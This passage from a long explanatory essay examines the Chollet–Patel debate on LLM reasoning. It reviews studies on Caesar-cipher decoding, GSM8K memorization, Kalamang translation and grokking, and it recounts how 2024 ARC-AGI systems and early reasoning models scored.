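Patel said that even his most optimistic friends, who expected AGI within a couple of years, didn't think scaling alone was enough. They wanted to add slow, deliberate reasoning, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and thought this would be fairly straightforward once the large model existed. Patel's own forecast also relied on more than pre-training. In his essay, he gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040.

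Chollet thought Patel's friends were wrong about which part was hard. He said that scaling up the memory was the easy part and that the reasoning they planned to add was "everything". But the hybrid system he proposed also relied on neural networks, so he and Patel's friends agreed that pre-training was useful and that something was missing. They disagreed about how hard the missing part would be to build.

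The ARC record is discouraging for pre-training alone. Between 2020 and early 2024, the largest base models (models with pre-training only) grew more than 10,000-fold, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test's second version. Over the same period, ARC scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, as Chollet noted in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). GPT-4.5, a still larger model, scored 10.3% in ARC Prize's 2025 table. In a talk that year, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet called this clear evidence that pre-training alone doesn't produce flexible intelligence. Someone who accepts Patel's saturation argument could reply that the other curves also began with scores like 0, 5 and 10%, but five points is a small gain for a 10,000-fold increase in size.

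The more modest view fits these scores easily, which also makes it harder to test, because any successful system that includes an LLM could seem to confirm it. A fairer test would combine the same added methods with stronger and weaker base models and measure how much the results change. ARC may not be the best benchmark for this, since CompressARC got as far as it did without a base model.

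## Did the examples argued over in the interview hold up?

Besides ARC, Chollet and Patel argued about a simple cipher, a set of school math problems, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and an odd effect in the training of small networks. Researchers have tested all four, and the results don't fully support either man.

### Caesar ciphers

A Caesar cipher, or shift cipher, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To encode "learn" with a shift of nine, we count nine letters on from each letter, starting again at A after Z:

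```
l → u    12 + 9 = 21
e → n     5 + 9 = 14
a → j     1 + 9 = 10
r → a    18 + 9 = 27, and 27 − 26 = 1
n → w    14 + 9 = 23
```

The result is "unjaw". To decode it, we count back nine letters.

Chollet told Patel that LLMs could solve Caesar ciphers with shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but would fail with an arbitrary number like nine. He concluded that they had memorized particular cases of the algorithm. If they could work out the general procedure, he said, the size of the shift wouldn't matter, because a bigger shift doesn't make the problem more complex.

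The main evidence for the Caesar cipher example was published nine months before the interview. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding 100 ordinary English sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts, giving it the shift and one example. GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences right at shift 1, 76% at shift 3, 51% at shift 13 and less than 3% at every other shift. Shifts 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used shift 3, and people on internet forums use shift 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

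Chollet was right about a shift of nine but wrong about a shift of five, where GPT-4 also failed. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because GPT-4 scored 2% at a shift of two, between two shifts where it scored over 75%. That is hard to explain if it was using one procedure for all of them.

GPT-4's errors also suggest that it was partly guessing at likely text. When it had to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" at shift 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even at shift 13, its accuracy fell from 51% to 13% when the right answer was a jumble of words, although decoding a jumble takes the same steps.

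McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for LLMs, but said explicitly that they were not claiming LLMs can't do them. In most of their tests, GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any steps.

A month after the interview, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) reported results for GPT-4 decoding seven-letter strings one letter at a time, writing down each letter before giving the whole word. Its accuracy, which had been zero at most shifts without these steps, rose to an average of 32%. Accuracy was still highest at shift 13, which is a sign of memorization, since 13 is the furthest that any letter can be from its original. But it otherwise fell gradually from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered as the shift approached 25.

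The recovery makes sense if GPT-4 was counting along the alphabet in whichever direction was shorter. Going back 25 letters leads to the same place as going forward one, so a shift of *n* takes the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n* steps. If each step carries a small risk of error, shifts near 13 will go wrong most often. GPT-4 also sometimes moved a letter the right distance in the wrong direction, a mistake that is easier to explain if it was counting than if it was looking up a stored table. Chollet's premise that the size of the shift shouldn't matter is true of a computer program, but not of a general procedure that makes occasional errors.

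Prabhakar and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, and its score was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could therefore do the underlying arithmetic at any shift, and most of its trouble came from working with letters. They also told it to think of each decoded letter but write an asterisk instead. Working step by step then no longer helped, so the benefit had depended on writing out the letters. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was both memorizing and reasoning, with a lot of noise in the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, leading models from Anthropic and Meta, showed similar trends.

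At the end of 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o on shift nine in both directions (*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025). The table shows how often the model got the whole text right, with each figure based on 25 texts.

| Task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
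| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Chollet had talked about coding a message, and he was right about encoding at shift nine but wrong about decoding. GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions when it decoded and gave only a final answer when it encoded, which probably explains much of the difference.

Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write a Python function along with its answer. The functions worked for every shift and every kind of text, but GPT-4o's own answers were no better than before. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorized the code, and they may well be right, because writing such a function is a standard exercise for beginners. But a function that works for any shift is the general form of the algorithm, so GPT-4o had what Chollet had said LLMs don't encode, though it couldn't reliably apply the algorithm without running the code.

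Reasoning models, trained to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have mostly closed the gap between common and rare shifts. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. On ordinary sentences, o1 did about equally well at shifts 13 and 12, though it wrote much more before answering at shift 12. On less natural sentences, shift 13 was still easier.

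*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives the most complete later figures. It tested models on 25 seven-letter strings at each of the 25 shifts, with a simple request to work step by step. Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o got 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, got 98.4% at its highest setting. That is ten errors in 625 attempts, too few for it to have failed on all 25 strings at a shift of nine or any other shift.

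These strings were relatively easy ones that resemble English words. Nonsense still caused errors in early 2025, when Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" at shift three. It failed all five times, always with a letter or two wrong or out of order. In *CipherBank* (2025), a test with a wider range of ciphers, reasoning models also often came close to the right text without getting it exactly right. These near misses look like slips in carrying out a correct procedure. Chollet's claim described GPT-4 well when it answered immediately, but it didn't hold for models that write out their work.

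### School arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problem about the ages of 30 students, discussed earlier, comes from it. When Patel said that models scored 95% on GSM8K, Chollet replied, "that's a memorization benchmark."

Patel pointed to an experiment that seemed to refute this. The data company Scale AI had paid people to write a new version of the test, called GSM1k, without help from language models. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 by selling them. Each share has to gain $4, so the selling price should be $44.

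A new test is only useful here if it is as hard as the old one, GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. They also threw out new problems that failed their checks, which left 1,205 of 2,108. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so couldn't have trained on it, also did about equally well on both tests.

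Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral consistently did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own questions also tended to have larger drops, so they had probably memorized some of the test. But the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new ones.

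Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had learned elementary reasoning than that the leading companies had been better at keeping GSM8K out of their training data. They pointed out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

The GSM1k results show that the best models had not memorized the answers. Chollet, however, was talking about program fetching, which relies on memorized templates, not memorized answers. GSM1k's problems were written to resemble GSM8K's, so they are of the same types, and a model with enough templates should do just as well on them. Patel's evidence was sound, but it refuted a narrower claim than Chollet's.

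Four months after the interview, researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tests the disagreement more directly. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The class of 30 could become a class of 60 or 90, but not 50, because a third of 50 isn't a whole number. They tested 25 models.

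Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though a system that fetches templates should find them easy, since the right template is the same every time. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names, and scores fell further as the questions got longer. In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues lowered scores by up to 65% by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, as if the class problem had mentioned that five of the students wear glasses. The researchers concluded that LLMs imitate the steps they saw in training rather than reason logically.

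There are several problems with this conclusion. One is that Mirzadeh and colleagues treat variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Google's small Gemma2-9B model, the best and worst of the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points. But some variation is inevitable in sets of only 100 questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the names and numbers. Its score on a set will have a standard deviation of

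```
√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points
```

Across 50 sets, we would then expect luck alone to produce scores from about 71 to 89, a spread of 18 points. Gaps of 12 or 15 points therefore don't show that a model is sensitive to the choice of numbers.

A better sign of contamination is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new set. But all the models took the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would seem to have memorized them. To guard against this, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that models could still do the arithmetic, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

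Their conclusion is also broader than their results. They describe the drop from the old questions to the new versions as negligible for both GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. If changing the numbers reveals an absence of reasoning, these two models' scores should have dropped noticeably too.

The results with irrelevant clauses are more damaging. A distracting clause makes a question look like one type of problem when it is really another, which is where we would expect a system that fetches templates to go wrong. The models struggled even when their prompts included worked examples with similar distractions, so a misunderstanding about the rules of the test can't be the whole explanation. People also learn in school to use every number in a word problem, and without human scores on the same questions it's hard to know how bad the models' results are. Still, these results support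 Chollet better than anything in the original GSM8K scores.

### Kalamang

Gemini 1.5 translated Kalamang, a language from eastern Indonesia. Patel said that Gemini could "basically" speak it, and that he couldn't learn to put Spanish sentences together from a dictionary himself.

The test behind this example is Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). Patel mentioned a grammar book and a dictionary, but MTOB has a third part. As *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on how models handle long documents, describes it, the material also includes 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The grammar book itself has many more translated examples. Linguists usually print these with a gloss, a word-by-word key. In Spanish, one would look like this:

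```
Me       gusta      el     pan
to-me    pleases    the    bread
"I like bread"
```

Someone who has seen this example and can look up "vino" will probably guess that "Me gusta el vino" means "I like wine", even without knowing that the thing a person likes is the subject of the verb. So when Gemini translated a Kalamang sentence correctly, it might have learned the grammar from the book's explanations or adapted the nearest translated example.

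*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), by Aycock and colleagues, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing Gemini's translations when it was given only the book's translated sentences, the rest of the book without them, or the whole book. In one example, Gemini got a few words right without the translated sentences but lost the overall meaning. It got the general meaning with the whole book, and was more accurate with only the translated sentences. For producing correct grammar, the sentences could be more useful than the grammar explanations, but the explanations sometimes helped with vocabulary. In another example, Gemini got "one hundred" right without the translated sentences and missed it when given only those sentences.

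The model therefore seems to have learned mostly from the translated sentences. That makes the achievement less impressive than Patel suggested when he presented it as learning a language from a description, because LLMs were already known to be good at learning from examples.

Chollet's explanation, that Gemini had found a template in its training data, doesn't work very well either. A template could cover how to use a gloss or how languages tend to mark negation, but not the Kalamang words or how they fit together, which had to come from the prompt unless Gemini had already trained on Kalamang. If a person used a good general education to translate an unfamiliar language, we would say they had learned something. Patel made roughly this claim about pre-training. By Chollet's formula, Gemini needed little new experience but brought a huge amount of prior knowledge, so we can't judge its intelligence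 from this example.

Gemini may have seen some Kalamang before. Patel said that the language wasn't in the training data, and *Cartridges* describes it as having virtually no presence on the web. *SIEVE* (2026), which used MTOB to study how models can absorb written material into their weights, says the internet has essentially one grammar book of the language. One book could be enough if a model trained on it. But if Gemini had already known Kalamang well, it should have mattered much less which parts of the book were in its prompt. Contamination is a bigger worry for newer models, since MTOB has been in use for years. *SIEVE* leaves out sample questions partly to avoid leaking the test.

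### Grokking

Patel's other example was grokking, a recent name for the late switch from memorizing to generalizing. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) credits Power and colleagues with identifying the effect in modern networks, but Chollet told Patel that people had observed it for decades.

The standard example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. The Caesar cipher uses the same arithmetic with 26 letters instead of 12 hours. In a typical experiment the clock has 113 positions, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers train a small network on some of these pairs and hold back the rest.

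At first the network gets the training sums right and the held-back sums wrong, as it would if it had stored a list of answers. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the held-back sums rises sharply without any new examples. Patel took this as evidence that the same network can memorize first and generalize later.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, and examined their weights and internal activity. The networks did addition by turning around a circle:

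1. The network converts each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. It adds the angles, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here the total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. It scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the total. The best match for 60° is 2.

The score in step 3 is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, so a perfect match scores 1. With 113 positions, neighboring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once, some of which place neighboring numbers much further apart. If each number is 40 positions further round than the last, for instance, neighbors are 127° apart and the same wrong answer scores −0.61. When the network adds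 up the scores from all its circles, the right answer scores well above the others. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of these circles in the networks they studied, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

To check their explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's calculation and observed how its answers changed. They also followed the procedure as it developed, and found that the change wasn't as sudden as it looked. The network first memorizes, then gradually builds the circle procedure while the memorized answers are still there. In the third and last phase, it loses the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy jumps during this last phase because, until then, the memorized answers interfere with the general procedure.

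Networks can also learn modular addition in other ways. Other researchers got different internal procedures by changing the training settings, and researchers are still studying why training settles on a particular one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this for a simple two-layer network by what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism, in which some of the random starting weights happen to be well placed and training strengthens them.

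### Memorization plus compression

Chollet's reply was that grokking is an instance of the minimum description length principle. In full, the principle says that the best rule for explaining some data is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

```
length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained
```

One answer on the 113-position clock takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a list of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The line of code `return (a + b) % 113` produces every answer and is only 20 characters, or 160 bits, long. (This ignores the length of the programming language, which would be the same for any rule written in it.) But a list of answers to only 20 sums would take about 136 bits, which is less than the code. Memorizing can therefore take fewer bits than a general rule until there are enough examples.

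Training often includes a penalty for large weights, which favors simpler solutions without the network having to count bits. Any such pressure toward simplicity is called regularization. Chollet described a process he called "memorization plus regularization," in which the network starts with a memorized list and regularization keeps pruning it until the result is simple enough to work on new cases.

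The research supports him on the role of simplicity but contradicts him on how the change happens. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied built a rule alongside a list of answers and then discarded the list, rather than trimming the list down into the rule. It's hard to see why we should still call the result memorization, because the finished network calculates sums that were never in its training data, using a procedure its designers didn't give it.

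When Patel suggested that this should be called generalization, Chollet agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization." He thus conceded Patel's immediate point, that ordinary training can take a network from memorized answers to a general rule, and weakened his own argument from the cipher. He had treated GPT-4's failure at most shifts as a sign of how LLMs work, but a tiny transformer can learn the same kind of wrap-around addition in general form if it gets enough of the right training. The cipher results are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 was trained on than of what a network can represent.

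Chollet didn't concede the larger claim, that bigger models will progress from learning general rules to having a general ability to learn. Grokking is weak evidence for that claim. The network learns one task, slowly, from many examples. By the scale in Chollet's 2019 paper, this is local generalization, because the held-back sums come from the same table as the training sums. The finished network can only apply the rule it found in training, so if we change the clock from 113 positions to 114, it has to train again. Patel needed a case in which learning some tasks helps a network learn quite different ones faster, and a network that only does addition can't show this.

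## How far did ordinary language models get on ARC in 2024?

Near the end of the interview, Patel said two friends, Ryan and Buck, had stayed up the night before trying to solve ARC with Claude 3 Opus. They told him they had scored 25% on the public puzzles just by changing how they prompted the model. They showed Claude some other ARC puzzles with the reasoning written out and put the grids in a format it could read more easily. Claude then wrote Python code to produce the answer.

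Chollet said that adding a code interpreter was legitimate but training on millions of generated puzzles was not, so the friends' method met his standard. The contest record of about 34% was more questionable, because the system that held it had trained on millions of such puzzles.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

The friends were Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt switched from Claude to GPT-4o and reached 50% on public puzzles after about six days of work and $40,000 in usage fees. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method:

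1. GPT-4o gets the puzzle as an image and as several kinds of text, including a list of the connected shapes with chess-style coordinates. If the input and output grids are the same size, the text also lists the cells that change.
2. The prompt includes handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o reasons about the rule, then writes a Python program for it. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
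3. Ordinary software runs every program on the demonstrations.
4. If few programs pass, the software picks 12 near misses. GPT-4o sees what each one produced and what it should have produced, and writes about 3,000 corrected versions in all.
5. The programs that reproduce every demonstration vote on the test grid, and the three most popular answers become the three guesses.

The vote matters because a wrong program can fit all the demonstrations. In the falling-cells puzzle from the first section, a program that moves every color to the bottom row fits both demonstrations but fails the test. Voting produces the right answer only if enough of the other programs stack the cells.

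Greenblatt's scores on 100 public puzzles rose with the number of programs:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts, plus corrections | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs per puzzle added about three percentage points. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without the correction step. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle, even with corrections.

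When ARC Prize checked Greenblatt's system, it scored 42% on the full public set and 43% on the semi-private set, so the secrecy of the puzzles does not explain the drop from 50%. Greenblatt had submitted a version that wrote fewer programs. The leaderboard also allowed two guesses instead of the three he had used, a change that lowered his score by two points in his own test. And he had tested only 100 of the 400 public puzzles, so luck could easily have shifted his score by five points.

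The similar scores of 42% and 43% are good evidence against recitation, because GPT-4o had probably seen the public puzzles in training but did no better on them. However, Greenblatt backed away from his claim to a record. The earlier contest leader, which scored 34% on the private set, had done about as well as he had on the public puzzles, and he wrote that he wouldn't have made the claim if he had known this.

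### Berman's evolving programs

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, read Greenblatt's post and built a system that devoted more of its effort to corrections. As he explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first batch of Python functions, and software ranks them by how many demonstrations they get right, then by how many individual cells. Claude then sees the code and mistakes of the best functions, called "parents", and writes a new generation. The cycle runs up to four times.

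Selecting only the highest scorers can discard the only function that solves a particular demonstration. Suppose 30 functions solve the first two demonstrations and one function solves only the third. If the top ten become parents, the selection drops that one function. Berman therefore also gave Claude prompts that combined several parents, including, for each demonstration, at least one parent that had solved it where possible.

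The system wrote at most 500 functions per puzzle and scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of the run as $2,900. In Berman's own comparison on 60 training puzzles, four generations of 50 functions solved 45, and a single batch of 200 solved 42. That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear how much the evolution contributed.

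### Did the models learn from the demonstrations?

Chollet had told Patel that an ordinary LLM learns nothing while it answers, because its weights are frozen. Greenblatt thought his result counted against this, and argued that these three claims can't all be true:

- Getting about 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing among several thousand programs doesn't count as learning.
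- Current LLMs never learn while they answer.

Greenblatt rejected the third. Several thousand random Python programs would solve practically nothing, so GPT-4o must have used the demonstrations to get close to the right rule. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its prompt without any change to its weights. Greenblatt didn't think GPT-4o was good at it, and said humans were much better at learning.

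The first claim is the easiest to doubt, because the 2020 contest entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles by brute force. Greenblatt acknowledged this kind of worry but thought it applied much less to his method. He seems right, because the 2020 programs searched through grid operations that people had chosen for ARC, while GPT-4o had to come up with its own.

Another objection came from a reader on the Redwood Research blog, who thought that needing 5,000 programs showed more luck than reasoning and that a system needing fewer than 500 would be more convincing. Greenblatt replied that he got 26% with 128 samples per puzzle, and later 36% with about 256 and only two guesses. This largely answers the objection about luck, though people consider far fewer possibilities.

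Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so any learning is in the transcript, not the model. This is true, and it would matter a great deal for an office assistant that has to improve from month to month. But ARC can't show whether it matters for intelligence, because each puzzle has its own rule and a solver doesn't need to remember earlier puzzles.

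Chollet didn't treat the result as a defeat. In remarks that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, he called an LLM with a code interpreter "neurosymbolic", meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules or code. That made it much like the hybrid he had recommended to Patel. Greenblatt answered that if any model with access to Python counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary isn't very interesting. Human programmers need an interpreter too. A commenter replied that an LLM could still disprove the claim by getting a high score when it returned the answer grids directly.

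### Test-time training

Jack Cole's system, the contest leader at the time of the interview, returned the grids directly. For each puzzle, it trained a fresh copy of the model on the demonstrations before answering, a technique called test-time training.

Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, explain where the practice material comes from. The software holds back one demonstration and treats it as a question, which works because the answer is already known. It then makes many variants by rotating or flipping the grids, changing the colors, and shuffling the order of the demonstrations. Here is one variant of the falling-cells puzzle, with the grids turned clockwise and new colors:

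```
Demonstration           Practice question and answer

0 0 0     0 0 0         0 0 6     6 0 0
0 0 8  →  8 0 0         0 0 0  →  0 0 0
1 0 0     1 0 0         0 4 0     4 0 0
```

The cells now slide left instead of falling, but the rule is otherwise the same. After a short round of training on such variants, the model answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real question. The software undoes these changes in the answers and submits the most common ones. Voting helps because wrong answers can differ from the correct grid in many ways, so they seldom match each other.

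Neither original demonstration has two colored cells in the same column, so the model can't learn from the practice puzzles that falling cells stack. It must have learned that in its earlier training. Test-time training can help a model find the rule that fits, but it adds no information beyond the demonstrations.

Cole and Osman's results on the private set show how much it helped. They trained their medium-sized model on all their training data, and the other two on only about a tenth of it:

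| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, a tenth of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Medium, all the data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, a tenth of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Chollet had told Patel that Cole's approach would score 1–2% without test-time training. That was a bit low for the later version, but he was right that most of the score depended on test-time training. The first two columns give Patel's view some support, since the large model scored higher there despite having much less training data. With test-time training, the medium model overtook it. The two models differ in both size and data, so the table can't separate their effects, but the large model's extra size clearly didn't make up for the missing data.

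Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT tested the technique more systematically in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They first trained small Llama models on generated puzzles. On 80 public puzzles, test-time training then made the smallest model, with a billion parameters, nearly six times as accurate. Without the rotated, flipped and recolored variants, it solved 55% fewer puzzles. It solved 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one set of added weights instead of each having its own. This drop suggests that the model was adapting to each puzzle, not just getting more practice at ARC in general.

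Akyürek and colleagues at MIT used their method to raise the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the full public set from 18.3% to 47.1%. They then applied the method to a model from a group at Cornell and got 53%. Adding the Cornell group's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, about the same as the 60.2% average that LeGris and colleagues found for people with two attempts. But the combined system got only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. The MIT team suspected that these puzzles differed more from the training material, and acknowledged that Llama might have seen the public ones.

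One result from the MIT team gives some support to Chollet's view that test-time training is a form of program synthesis. Cornell's grid-predicting model had solved 42.2% of the puzzles that Cornell's program-writing model could solve, and with MIT's version of test-time training it solved 73.5% of them. This doesn't show that it solved them in the same way as the program-writing model.

### The results of the 2024 contest

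The contest ended in November, after 1,430 teams had made 17,789 submissions. Nobody reached 85%. Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, came first with 55.5%, but it didn't publish its code and so couldn't collect a prize. The $25,000 prize for the top score went to another team, the ARChitects, which also used test-time training. The table shows both teams' scores and those from the second leaderboard, where entrants could use any model, as ARC Prize (2024) announced them in December.

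| Entry | Approach | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and corrects programs | Semi-private | 53.6% |
| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training and program writing | Semi-private | 47.5% |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4o writes and corrects programs | Semi-private | 43% |
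| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | Semi-private | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | Semi-private | 5% |

The second leaderboard allowed about a thousand times as much computing as the contest, but the best scores on the two were nearly the same. This suggests that access to the biggest models was not decisive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, though, because the contest teams had trained their small models specifically for ARC and Berman had not trained his at all.

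Knoop wrote in ARC Prize's announcement that ARC's survival through five months of intense effort was strong evidence that nobody had the solution yet. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, exceeded all of these scores later the same month.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a large ensemble of the contest entries could score 81% on the private set. This was higher than any single entry scored, so different programs must have been solving different puzzles. Part of the rise in scores may also have come from repeated attempts at the same test. The private set had not changed since 2019, and contestants had submitted roughly 10,000 attempts at its 100 puzzles. Teams never saw the puzzles, but they saw their scores and could keep whatever changes happened to help.

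### What did the generalizing?

Some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the searches. Greenblatt estimated that with his first, simpler prompt, GPT-4o would have needed about 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%. With his best prompt, it needed about 4,000, so his work on prompting helped as much as sampling ten times as many programs. One commenter concluded that a person had devised the strategy and given GPT-4o part of the work.

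Greenblatt replied that much of his work had gone into making up for GPT-4o's poor vision. It couldn't reliably read the colors in a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and most people wouldn't say that helping someone read a puzzle is the same as doing the reasoning for them. He also designed one general procedure instead of writing rules for the hidden puzzles, and GPT-4o had to supply the part that was specific to each puzzle.

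The choice of model also seems to have mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4o at answering directly, and Berman got a higher score with it while using far fewer programs than Greenblatt. The two searches also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone. Berman drew a less favorable conclusion about LLMs than Greenblatt did. He found most of Claude's reasoning full of false statements, and thought that LLMs generalize badly but can make up for it with many guesses. He added that this works on ARC because the demonstrations make a guess easy to check, which is not true of most problems. Both views fit the results if the models could sometimes find the right rule but couldn't distinguish it from wrong ones.

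Generated puzzles are a bigger issue for the contest entries, and for the MIT and Cornell system, which trained on 400,000 of them. Cole and Osman admit that heavy training on ARC-like puzzles was indispensable. They deny that it leaked solutions, and say it taught the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a hypothesis against every example. Their figures partly support them, since the medium model scored 5% before test-time training and should have done well if it had simply stored the answers or the rules. It could still have stored many ARC-specific pieces, which test-time training then helped it find and combine.

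Test-time training can work without this preparation. Akyürek and colleagues also tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, with no generated puzzles beforehand, and accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The gain was much smaller than on ARC, but the model already did fairly well on these tasks and so had less room to improve.

By Chollet's definition, a system that needs hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles isn't very intelligent, even if it scores as well as a person. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested calling the 2024 results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that large amounts of data and computing beat knowledge that people build in by hand. That description fits the contest winners' systems better than Berman's, which did no training on ARC and relied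 on a search procedure he designed himself.

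## What did the reasoning models of late 2024 score on ARC?

In September 2024, while the ARC contest was still running, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM with an extra stage of reinforcement learning. It writes long chains of thought, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful chains more likely. Math and programming problems suit this training because software can check the answers.

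According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. A reasoning model's ARC score therefore depends on how much computing the tester pays for.

The first result was modest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 14% and took about 20 seconds per puzzle, while o1-preview took more than four minutes. The set has only 100 puzzles, so the four-point difference between o1-preview and Claude could easily be luck.

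The full version of o1 followed on 5 December. On 20 December, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for a preview of its successor, o3. The table below gives the scores and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The o1 figures come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). Low, medium and high are settings for how long o1 reasons.

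| Model | Test set | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Public | 1 | – | – | 21.2% |
| o1-preview | Semi-private | 1 | – | – | 18% |
| o1, low | Semi-private | 1 | 7,000 | $0.43 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium | Semi-private | 1 | 13,000 | $0.79 | 31% |
| o1, high | Semi-private | 1 | 22,000 | $1.31 | 35% |
| o3 preview | Semi-private | 6 | 335,000 | $27 | 75.7% |
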